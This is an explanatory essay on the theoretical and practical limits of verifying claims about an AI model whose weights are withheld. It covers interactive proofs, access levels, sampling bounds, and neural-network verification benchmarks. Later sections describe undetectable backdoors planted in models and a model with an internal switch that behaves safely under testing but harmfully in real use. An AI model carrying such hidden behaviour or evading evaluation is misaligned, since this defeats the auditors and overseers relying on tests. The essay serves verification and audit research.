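# Theoretical Limits on Verifying Properties of an AI Model You Cannot Inspect

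## The verifier, the hidden model and the kinds of claim

Verifying a hidden AI model means checking a claim about a model whose owner will not hand it over. The verifier may be a regulator, an outside auditor, a customer or a foreign government. The claim may concern what the model does, how its owner made it, or whether it is the same model that an evaluator tested last month. Researchers in two older fields have worked on similar problems. Computer scientists have studied since the 1980s how a weak party can check the statements of a stronger one it does not trust, and arms control specialists have long had to check the declarations of states that are reluctant to allow inspections.

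A current AI model consists of a fairly short program and a very long list of numbers, called weights, which determine how the program turns an input into an output. Training sets the weights by running an optimisation procedure over a large body of data, adjusting the numbers little by little until the outputs improve. A shorter round of adjustment afterwards, called fine-tuning, shapes the model's behaviour. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer requests. Training and inference both need large numbers of specialised chips, whose computing power is usually called compute.

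*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, points out that anyone with a copy of a model's weights can run the model without having paid for its training and without the owner's safeguards. Trade-secret and export-control law may also limit who can see inside the model. Owners have reason to worry about theft, too. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, relays a Financial Times report that puts both companies at or just below level 3 of 5 on a security scale from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. Level 3 keeps out criminal gangs but not skilled hackers who work for a government. An owner with security at that level will not welcome another copy of the weights on an auditor's computer.

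Governments still want assurance. *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) relays an Axios report that the National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence service, reviews unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. In that case the government is dealing with companies under its own jurisdiction, but verification is harder between rival states. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues), a study of how states could check one another's compliance with AI agreements, describes a tradeoff between transparency and security, because the evidence that shows compliance can also expose capabilities and weak points. One of its examples is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal verification protocol, partly because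 effective checks would have exposed the trade secrets of civilian biotechnology to inspectors. The severity of the tradeoff depends on how much a check reveals beyond whether a state complies, and a check that revealed nothing else might avoid the tradeoff entirely.

### Prover, verifier and two kinds of error

The prover, or owner, holds the model and makes claims about it. The verifier wants assurance that those claims are true but does not trust the prover. The prover may be honest, but the verifier needs a procedure that works even if the prover is dishonest.

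Shafer (2026), in *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*, describes a seller who offers a model for $1,000,000 and says that good data and good training went into it. The buyer tries the model on some test examples and measures 80% accuracy. The buyer cannot decide whether to pay from this measurement alone, because 80% may be the best anyone could do on a hard task, or it may be shoddy work on an easy one. The buyer could find out by collecting data and training a rival model, but a buyer who can do that does not need the seller. Shafer therefore requires that verification take fewer resources than learning.

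Two probabilities describe how well a verifier's procedure works:

- Completeness: if the claim is true and the prover follows the procedure honestly, the verifier accepts with probability at least 1 − α.
- Soundness: if the claim is false, then whatever the prover does, the verifier accepts with probability at most β.

Completeness has to hold only for the honest prover, while soundness has to hold against every strategy a dishonest prover could use, including ones nobody has thought of yet. Catching past cheats therefore does not establish soundness. Evaluators who test AI models for dangerous capabilities call similar errors false negatives, where the test misses a danger, and false positives, where it overstates one.

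A low value of either error rate is not enough on its own, because a verifier can avoid ever failing an honest prover (α = 0) by accepting every claim, or avoid ever accepting a false claim (β = 0) by rejecting every claim. Lowering one rate can also raise the other. Suppose a single round of checking accepts a false claim half the time and fails an honest prover 1% of the time. If the verifier runs twenty independent rounds and requires the prover to pass all of them, a false claim survives with probability 1/2²⁰, about one in a million. But an honest prover now fails about 18% of the time, which under a treaty between states would mean accusing a compliant state of a violation.

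1 − β is also not the probability that an accepted claim is true. If α = β = 5% and the verifier initially gave the claim a 10% chance of being true, acceptance guarantees a probability of only about 68%. Raising that figure requires lower error rates or other evidence.

Many cryptographic procedures are guaranteed to be sound only against provers with limited computing power. *Sable* (2026), a system for proving that a language model really produced a given output, has a guarantee of this kind. The chance that the verifier accepts a false statement is at most about Q × 2^−103.4, where Q is the number of times the prover evaluates a hash function, which the analysis treats as perfectly random. A prover that could make 2⁶⁰ evaluations, roughly a billion billion, would succeed less than once in ten trillion attempts. The bound gives no guarantee against a prover with unlimited computing power.

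A third quantity is often only implicit in the wording of the claim: how false the claim has to be before the verifier must reject it. In the definition Shafer presents, the verifier has to reject only models whose error exceeds the best achievable in their class by more than a tolerance ε. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) similarly relaxes soundness, accepting outputs that are only approximately correct. Some tolerance is usually reasonable, but it belongs in the statement of the guarantee because a dishonest prover will make full use of it.

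### How much the verifier can reach

The standard vocabulary for access to AI models comes from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) applies it to AI audits. With black-box access, an auditor can ask the model questions and read its answers. As far as was publicly known when the paper appeared, outside audits of the leading systems consisted mostly of this. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inside, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access is full access to the model, including its weights, the intermediate values it computes (its activations) and the ability to fine-tune it. The paper also introduces two categories. With "de facto white-box" access, an auditor can run any procedure on the model through an interface but cannot copy the weights. "Outside-the-box" access covers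 documents, source code, training data and internal test results.

They argued that an auditor can show that a failure exists by asking a question that produces it, but that no finite number of questions can guarantee its absence unless the auditor assumes something more about the model. Understanding the model's inner workings can also provide evidence of absence, though this is hard in large models. They concluded that auditors should say what access they had, and that audits meant to be thorough need more than black-box access.

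Later work has refined this scale. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates access to the model from the information that comes with it and from the time allowed. In one recent case, that time was less than a week. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) defines access by what an investigator can obtain, whatever their official role, and notes that anything beyond black-box access needs the cooperation of whoever holds the model.

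That cooperation is the weak point when the verifier distrusts the owner. An owner might provide an interface that returns the model's activations on request, which counts as at least grey-box access on the 2024 scale. But the owner's servers produce the numbers, and the verifier cannot tell from the numbers alone whether they came from the model in question. The verifier has more statements from the owner but has not necessarily seen more of the model. For a distrustful verifier, the levels of access therefore have to reflect what it can rely on as well as what it can see.

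At the lowest level of access, the verifier can only send inputs and read outputs. Even this exposes the owner to distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the answers. *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (Kelley, 2026) reports a warning about distillation from three US security agencies.

In the next case, the verifier can question the model and also gets help from its owner, whom it does not trust. The owner supplies logs, documents, explanations or specially constructed answers, and the verifier checks them before believing them. This help can still be useful if checking it is easier than producing it, which is the idea behind interactive proofs. In an interactive proof, an untrusted prover exchanges messages with a weaker verifier and can convince it of true claims, but almost never of false ones.

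The owner of a committed model has published a commitment, a short cryptographic value that fixes the weights without revealing them. The owner can then prove statements only about those weights. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a scheme in which a model's trainer proves facts about it to an auditor, soundness means that the trainer cannot substitute weights outside the commitment or claim a score that the committed weights do not reach. But a commitment alone does not guarantee that the weights have the properties a proof assumes. *Sable*'s guarantee, for example, assumes that the committed weights lie within a certain numerical range. Anyone can confirm this when the weights are public, but when they are secret, the assumption depends on the party that made the commitment, which the verifier distrusts.

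Joint computation goes further by running the verifier's secret test on the owner's weights so that each party sees the result but not the other's input. Secure multiparty computation does this with cryptography alone. Trusted hardware uses a chip that runs code in isolation and signs a statement of what it ran, so the verifier has to trust the chip. This level of access comes close to de facto white-box access, but the verifier doesn't have to take the owner's word for what the interface computed. Brundage and colleagues mention a trial of trusted hardware by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, on small systems that were not in production.

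At the highest level of access, the verifier holds the full weights and can run the model, take it apart and retrain it at will. Even then, the weights do not come with a trustworthy record of how they were made or a list of the other files their owner keeps, so Casper and colleagues were right to list outside-the-box information separately.

### Four claims about one model

Suppose State A owns a powerful language model and refuses to show its weights. State B has signed an agreement with A and wants to know whether A is keeping to it. A makes four claims.

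| Claim | What State A asserts | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The deployed model is the one that B tested | An output that came from other weights |
| Behaviour | The model gives forbidden help on at most a share p of requests | A true share above p |
| Training | The model's training used less than an amount C of computation | A true total of C or more |
| Absence | A has no other such model | One undeclared model, anywhere under A's control |

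Suppose the forbidden help is assistance with building a biological weapon, p is one request in 10,000, and C is 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

The value of every test depends on the identity claim. If B examines one model and A's users get another, B has learned nothing about what those users get. This can happen without fraud, and Brundage and colleagues warn of audits that examine a trial configuration and treat it as a stand-in for the deployed system, although a relaxed filter or a changed routing rule can alter the risk. The strength of the guarantee also varies. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* distinguishes full soundness from a narrower "other-model" soundness, defined relative to a stated distribution of alternative models. The narrower kind may be enough if B is worried that A will quietly swap in a different model of a familiar sort.

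The behaviour claim is about a frequency, and a frequency needs a population. Write D for the distribution from which the requests come. The claim is then that, for a request x drawn from D,

Pr[the model gives forbidden help on x] ≤ p,

where the probability also covers the model's own randomness, since a language model may answer the same request differently on different occasions. The choice of D carries a great deal of weight. A model can be nearly spotless on the requests of ordinary users and fail badly on those of a determined specialist, and both figures would be correct.

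The universal claim is that no input makes the model give forbidden help. It is stronger than the behaviour claim even when p is zero, because a frequency of zero under D doesn't rule out forbidden help on inputs that D never produces. B will care about the difference if it expects someone to search for such an input.

The training claim is about the past. Two identical files of weights could have different histories, for instance if A trained one and copied the other. The parties also have to agree on whether only the main training run counts towards C, or fine-tuning and abandoned attempts as well.

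The absence claim is about State A, including all its data centres and storage, rather than about the model. Harack and colleagues describe an asymmetry in the burden of proof that applies fully here. A state can show that it has a capability by demonstrating it, but to show that it lacks one, or that it has no secret team at work, it has to assemble many kinds of evidence, and the other side can always ask about a place nobody has looked. The claim also needs a definition of "such" a model, based for example on training computation or on what the model can do.

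### Impossible, possible in principle, affordable

Whether B can check a claim is a question with three quite different answers, and policy debates often run them together.

A check may be impossible, meaning that no procedure available at the given level of access keeps both error rates low, however much time, money and computing power B uses. Showing this requires a mathematical argument, since the failure of all known methods is not enough. The result applies only to a particular claim, level of access and set of assumptions. Casper and colleagues, for example, qualify their statement about finite questioning with the phrase "without additional assumptions". If B obtains a commitment from the owner, or a reliable fact about how the model works, B may face a different problem.

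A check is possible in principle if a known procedure would work given enough computation and certain stated assumptions. Harack and colleagues make a related distinction between agreements that are verifiable in theory, because compliance or violation leaves evidence that could reach the verifier, and those that are verifiable in practice. The assumptions need monitoring because they can turn out to be false. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026), in a joint statement with OpenAI, disclosed that researchers at both companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while the post-quantum standards of the US standards institute NIST were unaffected. A verification scheme built on broken cryptography would no longer be sound, but the theorem behind it would still be correct because it assumes that the cryptography holds.

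A check is affordable today if somebody could carry it out now, on a model of the relevant size, at a price the parties would pay. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues published rough cost estimates for whole audits, which combine technical tests with documents, interviews and inspections. They put the lightest of their four levels of assurance, which takes a few weeks or months and relies mainly on black-box access, at $300,000 to $600,000. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. The top level, which they call "treaty-grade", is meant to withstand deliberate deception by a well-resourced owner. They judged it infeasible at the time and thought it might be ready in late 2027 if serious investment began soon.

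## Limits that remain even when the weights are open

Suppose State A relents and gives State B the complete weights. This removes the problems that secrecy caused for B. B can run the model on its own computers instead of trusting answers from A's servers, and it can ask as many questions as it has the computing power to run, without A knowing what they are. Having the weights helps much less with verifying the training and absence claims, which still requires evidence from outside the weights.

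The file determines how the model responds to every possible input, so B has the information needed to settle the universal claim that no input makes the model give forbidden help. But working out the answer from the file can take an enormous amount of work.

### What Rice's theorem does and doesn't rule out

Arguments that nobody could ever verify an AI model often rest on Rice's theorem. In 1953, Rice proved that no algorithm can take an arbitrary program and always decide correctly whether it has a given behavioural property, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. A behavioural property concerns what a program does rather than how its text looks. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, contrasts having "at most 100 states", a fact about a program's description that an algorithm can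 check, with safety, a fact about its behaviour.

Suppose B had a perfect checker for the property "never gives forbidden help". For any program M and any input w, B could write a program N that ignores its own input, runs M on w, and prints a piece of forbidden help once M finishes. N is harmful exactly when M stops on w, because otherwise it never prints anything. B could therefore use the checker to find out whether M stops on w, for every M and w, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

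The argument depends on programs that might run forever, but a deployed language model always stops. It takes an input of limited length and does a bounded amount of arithmetic on numbers of limited precision. N can't be such a model, because it has to wait for M however long M takes. A fixed network with bounded inputs has only finitely many possible inputs, so B could in principle try them all. The network's properties are therefore decidable, and the obstacle is the amount of computation needed to check them. Even *No Certificate for Alignment* (Ayushi Agarwal, 2026), which argues for strict limits on certification, accepts that models with fixed context windows and finite precision fall outside Rice's theorem.

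Gumbau Mezquita accepts this too for a single fixed system, but gives two arguments for impossibility in other cases. The first uses Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem, which implies that no algorithm can confirm every safety statement that is true of all finite machines, whatever their size. The second is that no algorithm can tell in general whether a property that a self-modifying system has today will survive its next modification. Neither argument stops B from checking one file, but the second means that B's certificate lapses when A retrains the model, so an agreement would need a new check for every version.

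Rice's theorem comes closer to applying when the model is part of an agent, a system that calls the model in a loop, writes files and runs programs. With unlimited time and storage, such a system could carry out any computation. B can keep the problem finite by checking a narrower claim, such as one about the agent's first million steps with a fixed amount of storage. That claim is decidable, though checking it may take far more computation than is practical.

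B might also hand the job to an AI checker. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* that an AI system cannot match human reasoning if it is both accurate and trusted. Accurate means that it never gives a wrong answer, though it may abstain, and trusted means that its users assume it is accurate. For the proof, they build a program from the checker itself. Users who trust the checker can easily prove that this program always finishes, but the checker has to abstain. B therefore loses completeness on some oddly constructed programs, but this doesn't lead the checker to approve anything unsafe.

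### From a million cases to 10⁹⁰

Suppose B wants to check that the output of a toy network with 20 inputs, each either 0 or 1, never reaches 1. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible input combinations. At a microsecond each, B can try them all in about a second and learn the answer with certainty. With 300 inputs there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, and a machine that tried a billion billion every second would need more than 10⁵⁴ times the present age of the universe.

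Language models have too many possible inputs to test them all, even when prompts are short. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are 10⁹⁰ different prompts of 18 tokens. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, note that a verifier who can only query the model, and who must never certify a false claim about all inputs, needs in the worst case about as many queries as there are inputs.

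With the weights, B may be able to do better. Suppose the toy network computes

output = max(0, x₁ + x₂ + … + x₃₀₀ − 299).

A network could output 1 when all 300 of its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. Anyone who reads its formula can see this, but someone who tests random combinations of inputs would almost certainly never find the one that produces a 1. So a large number of inputs does not by itself make an open network hard to check.

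A network is hard to check when its weights encode a hard puzzle. For example, the unit max(0, x₂ − x₁ − x₃) can encode the condition "x₁ is 1, or x₂ is 0, or x₃ is 1", because it outputs 1 if the inputs break the condition and 0 if they satisfy it. Such units, called ReLUs, are common in neural networks. A layer of them can represent a long list of conditions, and a final unit can output 1 minus the number of broken ones. The network can then output 1 if and only if some input satisfies the whole list.

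Deciding whether such an input exists is a problem called 3-SAT, which is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly, and an NP-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in the class. A fast method for checking every network would therefore give us a fast method for every problem in NP.

The puzzle also shows why B can settle a false universal claim more easily than a true one. One bad input disproves a false claim, and B can confirm this by running the model once. No single input can prove a true claim. A table of every input and its output would prove it, but the table would have 10⁹⁰ rows. Nobody knows a form of written proof that stays short for every true claim, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Exchanging messages with an untrusted prover can achieve more than a short written proof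 (the theorem IP = PSPACE).

The same asymmetry appears in verification software. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports on a benchmark of 100 networks made from 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables, half of which had a solution. Three of the seven tools settled all 100. A fourth, PyRAT, found a bad input in all 50 networks that had one, but proved its absence in only 9 of the other 50.

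The claim that no fast general method exists depends on P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems cannot be solved quickly even though their answers can be checked quickly. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both published proofs of an algebraic counterpart, VP ≠ VNP, in November, but that the original problem still needs new methods. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) relays rumours of unpublished results. If P turned out to equal NP and there were a practical algorithm for solving NP problems, B could check universal claims quickly, but much of the cryptography that other verification schemes rely on would fail.

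### How large a network verifiers can handle

NP-hardness describes the worst case, and many real networks are easier to verify. Most current tools take a range for each input from B and calculate a range that is certain to contain the output. If every value in that output range is safe, the network's output is safe for every input B allowed.

The calculated range is often too wide. Suppose a network copies an input x, between 0 and 1, into two units and subtracts one from the other. The output is always 0, but a simple tool that tracks each unit separately calculates a range from −1 to 1, because each unit can be anywhere between 0 and 1. Splitting the input range in half and analyzing each half separately narrows the result to between −0.5 and 0.5, and further splits narrow it more. But with 300 inputs, halving every range once produces 2³⁰⁰ pieces, so the better tools split selectively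 and track some relationships between units' values.

The 2025 competition is a good guide to what such tools can do. A case counts as settled if the tool proves the condition or finds an input that breaks it.

| Network | Parameters | Condition to check | Settled by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Correct advice over set ranges of 5 inputs | 186 of 186 |
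| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | Safety over the whole allowed range of 2–6 inputs | 12 of 12 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Same verdict for all points in a box around rewordings of a sentence | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same verdict when each pixel shifts by up to 1/255 | 125 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Same verdict when pixels of a given image change within limits | 18 of 18 |

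The last row makes verification look most capable, but it is the least relevant to State B. A proof about VGG-16 covers only inputs close to one chosen photograph. The networks tested on conditions that cover the entire range of inputs, as the universal claim does, have a few thousand parameters and at most six inputs. Language models are transformers, and on transformers with about a two-thousandth of VGG-16's parameters, the best tool left more than a third of the cases unresolved. A competing team proposed this benchmark and removed the easy images beforehand, so the success rate on ordinary images would be higher. A language model with 100 billion parameters would be about 700 times as large as VGG-16.

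Verification software can also give wrong answers, even when its method is sound in theory. One benchmark in the competition contained only false claims, each with a counterexample that the designers had hidden from the usual search methods. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, found all 50 counterexamples. Under the scoring that allowed for rounding errors, NeuralSAT wrongly certified 12 cases and CORA 18.

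Some recent work does verify narrower claims about language models. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) verifies one behaviour, the closing of quotation marks, at the scale of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The proof concerns a specially constructed component rather than the original model's own mechanism. It holds only for a declared set of inputs, and a counterexample is known outside that set.

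*BEAVER* (2025) instead bounds the probability that a model's answer to a single prompt breaks a rule that a program can check. It explores the tree of possible answers token by token and adds up the probabilities of the finished ones. If answers that obey the rule account for 97% of the probability, answers that break it account for 1%, and 2% remains unexplored, the true rate of violations lies between 1% and 3%. This could help B with the behaviour claim, one prompt at a time.

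### The certification trilemma

Agarwal turns the difficulty of checking networks into a general theorem. A verification procedure receives a system and answers "aligned" or "unaligned", where alignment is a mathematically defined score that depends on the system's behaviour over all inputs. The paper defines three desirable properties:

- Soundness: the procedure never certifies a misaligned system.
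- Completeness: it certifies every aligned system, and the certificate covers all inputs.
- Tractability: its running time grows at most polynomially with the number of parameters.

Soundness and completeness are stricter here than in State B's case because they allow no probability of error. According to the theorem, no procedure has all three properties.

One premise is that the systems to be checked include large ReLU networks. Agarwal cites a 2017 proof by Katz and others that checking such networks against linear conditions is NP-complete. If P ≠ NP, no tractable procedure can be both sound and complete for all such networks.

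Another premise is that for any finite set of test inputs, there are two systems that behave identically on all of them, although one is aligned and the other isn't. A tractable procedure can run only a limited number of tests, so it must give the same verdict to two systems that match on those tests. It is unsound if it certifies both and incomplete if it rejects both. Agarwal's example is a family of systems that output 1 when a number x between 0 and 1 exceeds a threshold θ, and that count as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. The systems with thresholds 0.04 and 0.06 differ only when x lies between those values, so a procedure that doesn't test any x in that range can't distinguish them.

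This argument from testing fails when the weights are open, because B can read θ directly. Agarwal's definition gives the procedure the system itself, but the proof assumes the procedure can only query the system. The paper also claims that the limit on testing would hold even if P = NP, which is true only for hidden models. The trilemma doesn't depend on the testing argument, though, since NP-hardness alone rules out having all three properties, provided that P ≠ NP.

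A verification method can combine any two of soundness, completeness and speed. Solvers such as Reluplex and Marabou treat the network as a set of logical and arithmetic constraints. They are sound and complete for linear conditions on bounded inputs, but may take exponential time. Range-tracking is sound and can be fast, but leaves some true claims uncertified. A pass mark on a benchmark is quick to apply and passes every system that reaches it, but may also pass a misaligned one. Agarwal places current alignment evaluations in this last group.

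The paper's own experiment is less convincing. Agarwal trained a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units to keep its output at 0.5 or more throughout a square. Range-tracking certified smaller squares inside it, up to 49% of its area, and was inconclusive on larger ones. Agarwal presents this as a loss of completeness. But the network was only 95% accurate on a grid of test points, so the condition may fail somewhere in the square, in which case a sound verifier should withhold the certificate.

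The theorem applies to procedures that must handle every network, but B has only one to check. A might have trained that network to be easy to verify, as some entrants' networks in the 2025 competition were. B could also accept a certificate that covers a limited set of inputs, or one with a stated error probability. For the second kind, sampling bounds give the number of questions B needs to ask. Agarwal asks anyone making a safety claim to state which property they gave up and what the remaining guarantee covers. That seems a sensible minimum for a treaty as well.

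### No formula for "harmless"

All of these methods need a precise statement to check. The competition's tools check inequalities between numbers, such as "the score for this class stays above all the others", but no formula defines "harmless". The same paragraph about a virus could help a vaccine researcher or a weapon builder, and whether it adds any danger depends on what the reader already knows. Open weights don't show who the reader is or what they know, because those are facts about the world outside the model.

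Translating plain-language rules into formal ones is error-prone even for simpler purposes. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, gives figures for automatic translation into two formal languages. In a logic for rules about the order of events, over 90% of translations were grammatical, but only 44% to 86% had the right meaning, depending on the method. In a language for planning problems, 96% were grammatical, but only 25% to 34% were correct. A sound checker given a wrong formula proves the wrong property, and its certificate looks the same as one for the right property.

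States A and B could agree on a substitute, such as defining forbidden help as any answer that a second network, the judge, scores above 0.9. The universal claim would then have an exact meaning, as a claim about the model and the judge joined into one larger network. But all of the judge's mistakes would carry over into any proof, and the larger network would be harder to check.

Rules about single actions also don't ensure that an agent completes its whole task safely. The survey describes a study in which a monitor intercepted up to 94% of individually unsafe actions, but this did not lead to agents completing their tasks safely.

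### Behaviour that a reader of the weights cannot find

Even with an agreed formula, careful study of the weights might not reveal a violation. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that, under cryptographic assumptions, some models can contain behaviour that stays hidden even from a reader who has all the weights and the training data.

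This is worse for a verifier than NP-hardness, which would hold even if the only hard networks were contrived ones. The models in this theorem look like the product of ordinary training. Any efficient test that approved honest models noticeably more often than altered ones would break the cryptographic assumptions. So if the altered models violate B's claim, an efficient, sound verifier must reject nearly all honest models of the same kind.

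The theorem for open weights describes a worst case. It covers two fairly simple kinds of model, one built on random features and the other with a single hidden layer, and both are far from a modern language model. The existence of such models is also no evidence that any particular owner has made one. These points are reassuring for a company that buys a model from a supplier it has reason to trust, but less so for State B, which wants a guarantee that holds whatever A does.

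B may be able to disable hidden behaviour without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the owner could prove it had followed an agreed training procedure, including its random choices, but this works only if the procedure is standardised. B could instead train the model a little further, though they show that some hidden behaviour survives this. B can also add random noise to each input, which can help provided B knows roughly how far the dangerous inputs lie from ordinary ones. However, it is unclear what adding a little noise to a written question would mean.

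In 2024 Goldwasser and three co-authors proved that a backdoor can be removed from a model without first being detected when the correct answers closely follow certain simple mathematical functions, such as linear or polynomial ones. Nobody has found such a function for judging whether an answer helps someone build a weapon.

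## What a verifier can learn from questions alone

Suppose that State A keeps its weights secret, and State B can only send questions to the model and read the answers. Suppose also that the model stays the same throughout the audit and answers B as it would answer any user who sent the same words. If A altered the answers, B would be worse off, so every limit that applies under this assumption also applies without it.

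B can learn something from the answers about the behaviour, universal and identity claims, but almost nothing about how much computation A used for training or which other models it owns.

### Query complexity and property testing

The query complexity of a task is the number of questions that a verifier with the best strategy must ask the worst-case model. It doesn't count the computation needed to choose the questions and analyse the answers. A lower bound on query complexity therefore applies even to a verifier with unlimited computing power, and it doesn't depend on an unproven conjecture such as P ≠ NP.

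Property testing is the study of what a tester can learn about a huge object from a small number of queries. The tester must accept objects that have a property and reject objects that are ε-far from having it, meaning that at least a share ε of their outputs would have to change for them to have the property. The tester may either accept or reject objects in between.

In 1990 Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld published a test of this kind for linear functions. It can be applied, for example, to a function f with 300 inputs and one output, all of them 0 or 1. Such a function is linear if its output is the sum of some fixed selection of the inputs, with 1 + 1 counted as 0. The tester picks two random settings of the inputs, x and y, and checks whether f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y). A linear function always passes, while a function that is ε-far from linear fails each round with probability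 at least ε. So 300 rounds, or 900 questions, will catch a function that is 1% away from linear at least 95% of the time. The number of questions needed doesn't depend on the number of possible input settings, which here is about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

However, a function that is linear everywhere except at one point will almost certainly pass, and so will a model that gives forbidden help on very few inputs. With few questions, B can check the behaviour claim that at most a small share of inputs produces forbidden help, but not that no input does.

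### How many answers a rate needs

To check the behaviour claim, B draws n requests independently from the agreed distribution D, and a judge marks each answer as forbidden help or not. Let q be the true rate of forbidden help and q̂ the rate in the sample. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, says that

Pr[ |q̂ − q| > e ] ≤ 2 exp(−2ne²).

If B wants the estimate to be within e of the truth with confidence 1 − d, it sets the right-hand side equal to d and solves for n:

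n = ln(2/d) / (2e²).

For a margin of one percentage point at 95% confidence, this gives ln(40)/0.0002, or 18,445 questions, regardless of the model's size. But a margin ten times narrower takes a hundred times as many questions. One percentage point is far too coarse for B, because A's limit is one request in 10,000, and a margin that narrow would take about 184 million questions.

Hoeffding's inequality holds for every possible rate, but it requires more answers than necessary when the rate is near zero. B can do much better by calculating how likely a clean record would be. If the true rate is q, the probability that all n answers are clean is (1 − q)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−qn). This bound falls below 5% once qn exceeds ln(20), or about 3. So after n clean answers, B can say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. B needs about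 30,000 clean answers to confirm A's limit of one in 10,000 at that confidence, and about three million to confirm a limit of one in a million.

Requiring zero failures will often reject an honest owner's model. If the true failure rate is half the limit, 30,000 questions will produce at least one failure 78% of the time. B can instead ask more questions and tolerate some failures. With about 314,000 questions and up to 22 failures allowed, a model exactly at the limit passes the test 5% of the time, and a model at half the limit fails it 5% of the time.

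Questions can be cheap to ask. *API-TAIL* (2026), which describes TokenRhythm Technologies' test for secretly swapped models, reports that 200 requests to commercial services running mid-sized models cost less than $0.16. At that price, three million requests would cost about $2,400, although a larger model or longer answers would cost more.

Judging the answers is harder. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, B should expect about 30 false alarms among 30,000 answers, but only three real failures if the model is at the limit. Experts would have to recheck every flagged answer. If the judge also misses half of the forbidden answers, B needs twice as many questions.

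A clean record is also evidence about the whole system, not the model alone. Casper and colleagues note that an auditor with only black-box access can't study input and output filters separately from the model. A filter might be responsible for most of the 30,000 clean answers, in which case they wouldn't show how the model would behave if someone stole the weights and ran them without the filter.

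### One bad input among N

The universal claim is much harder to verify. Suppose the model has N possible inputs and B wants to distinguish a model that is clean on all of them from one that gives forbidden help on exactly one. If the bad input is equally likely to be anywhere, B has an n/N chance of finding it with n different questions, so a 95% chance requires trying 95% of all inputs. If the inputs are the 10⁹⁰ possible prompts of 18 tokens, even 10³⁰ questions would give B only a 10⁻⁶⁰ chance.

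Choosing each question in light of the previous answers doesn't improve B's chances. Until B finds the bad input, every answer is exactly what the clean model would have given, so B could have worked out the whole sequence of questions in advance by questioning the clean model. The adaptive strategy therefore amounts to a fixed list of n questions, which succeeds with probability n/N. Choosing at random between several lists doesn't improve on this.

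The search takes even longer because a language model's answers are partly random. If the bad prompt produces forbidden help only 1% of the time, B has to send it about 300 times to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

Real models aren't arbitrary functions. Training makes their behavior very regular, so a model that helps with one phrasing of a dangerous request will often help with similar phrasings. If B knows that the model belongs to some restricted class, B may need very few questions. For example, B needs only 301 questions to determine a function that is a weighted sum of 300 inputs plus a constant. If B has a list of 1,000 models with fixed answers and knows that A's model is one of them, B can identify it with at most 999 questions, because each well-chosen question eliminates at least one candidate.

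Adaptive questions can also be useful when the model belongs to a restricted class. To find the threshold of one of Agarwal's systems, for example, B can ask about the midpoint between 0 and 1, discard the half that can't contain the threshold, and repeat. With twenty questions, B can locate the threshold to within a millionth. So the argument that adaptive questioning doesn't help applies only to the worst case.

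Smoothness helps too, but only when there are few inputs. Suppose a harm score never changes by more than the largest change in any single input, and B wants to show that it stays below 0.9. A score of 0.8 or less at one point is enough to show this for every point within 0.1 of it. Five well-placed questions can therefore cover the whole range of one input between 0 and 1, but the same spacing with 20 inputs requires 5²⁰ questions, or about 95 trillion.

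Language isn't smooth in this sense, since adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a request. Casper and colleagues also report that black-box methods don't reliably find failures that ordinary test sets miss, such as jailbreaks, inputs that get around a model's safeguards.

To rely on a restricted class, B also has to know that the model belongs to it. Questions alone can't establish this without exceptions, as the linearity test showed. B would need some other assurance, such as a proof about the model's structure.

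### A context that tests rarely reach

One bad prompt among 10⁹⁰ may do little harm if nobody ever types it. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) studies a more worrying case, in which a model behaves badly in a context that is rare in testing but common in use. For example, a self-driving car's tests may include very little snow, but a driver in a snowy region meets it on almost every trip.

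In the formal version, the model has an internal switch. While the switch is off, the model gives exactly the same answers as a safe model. The analysis uses four quantities:

- ε is the probability that a test question turns the switch on.
- δ is the probability that a request in real use turns it on, and is larger than ε.
- L is the difference in average harm between the two states, on a scale from 0 to 1.
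- m is the number of questions the evaluator asks.

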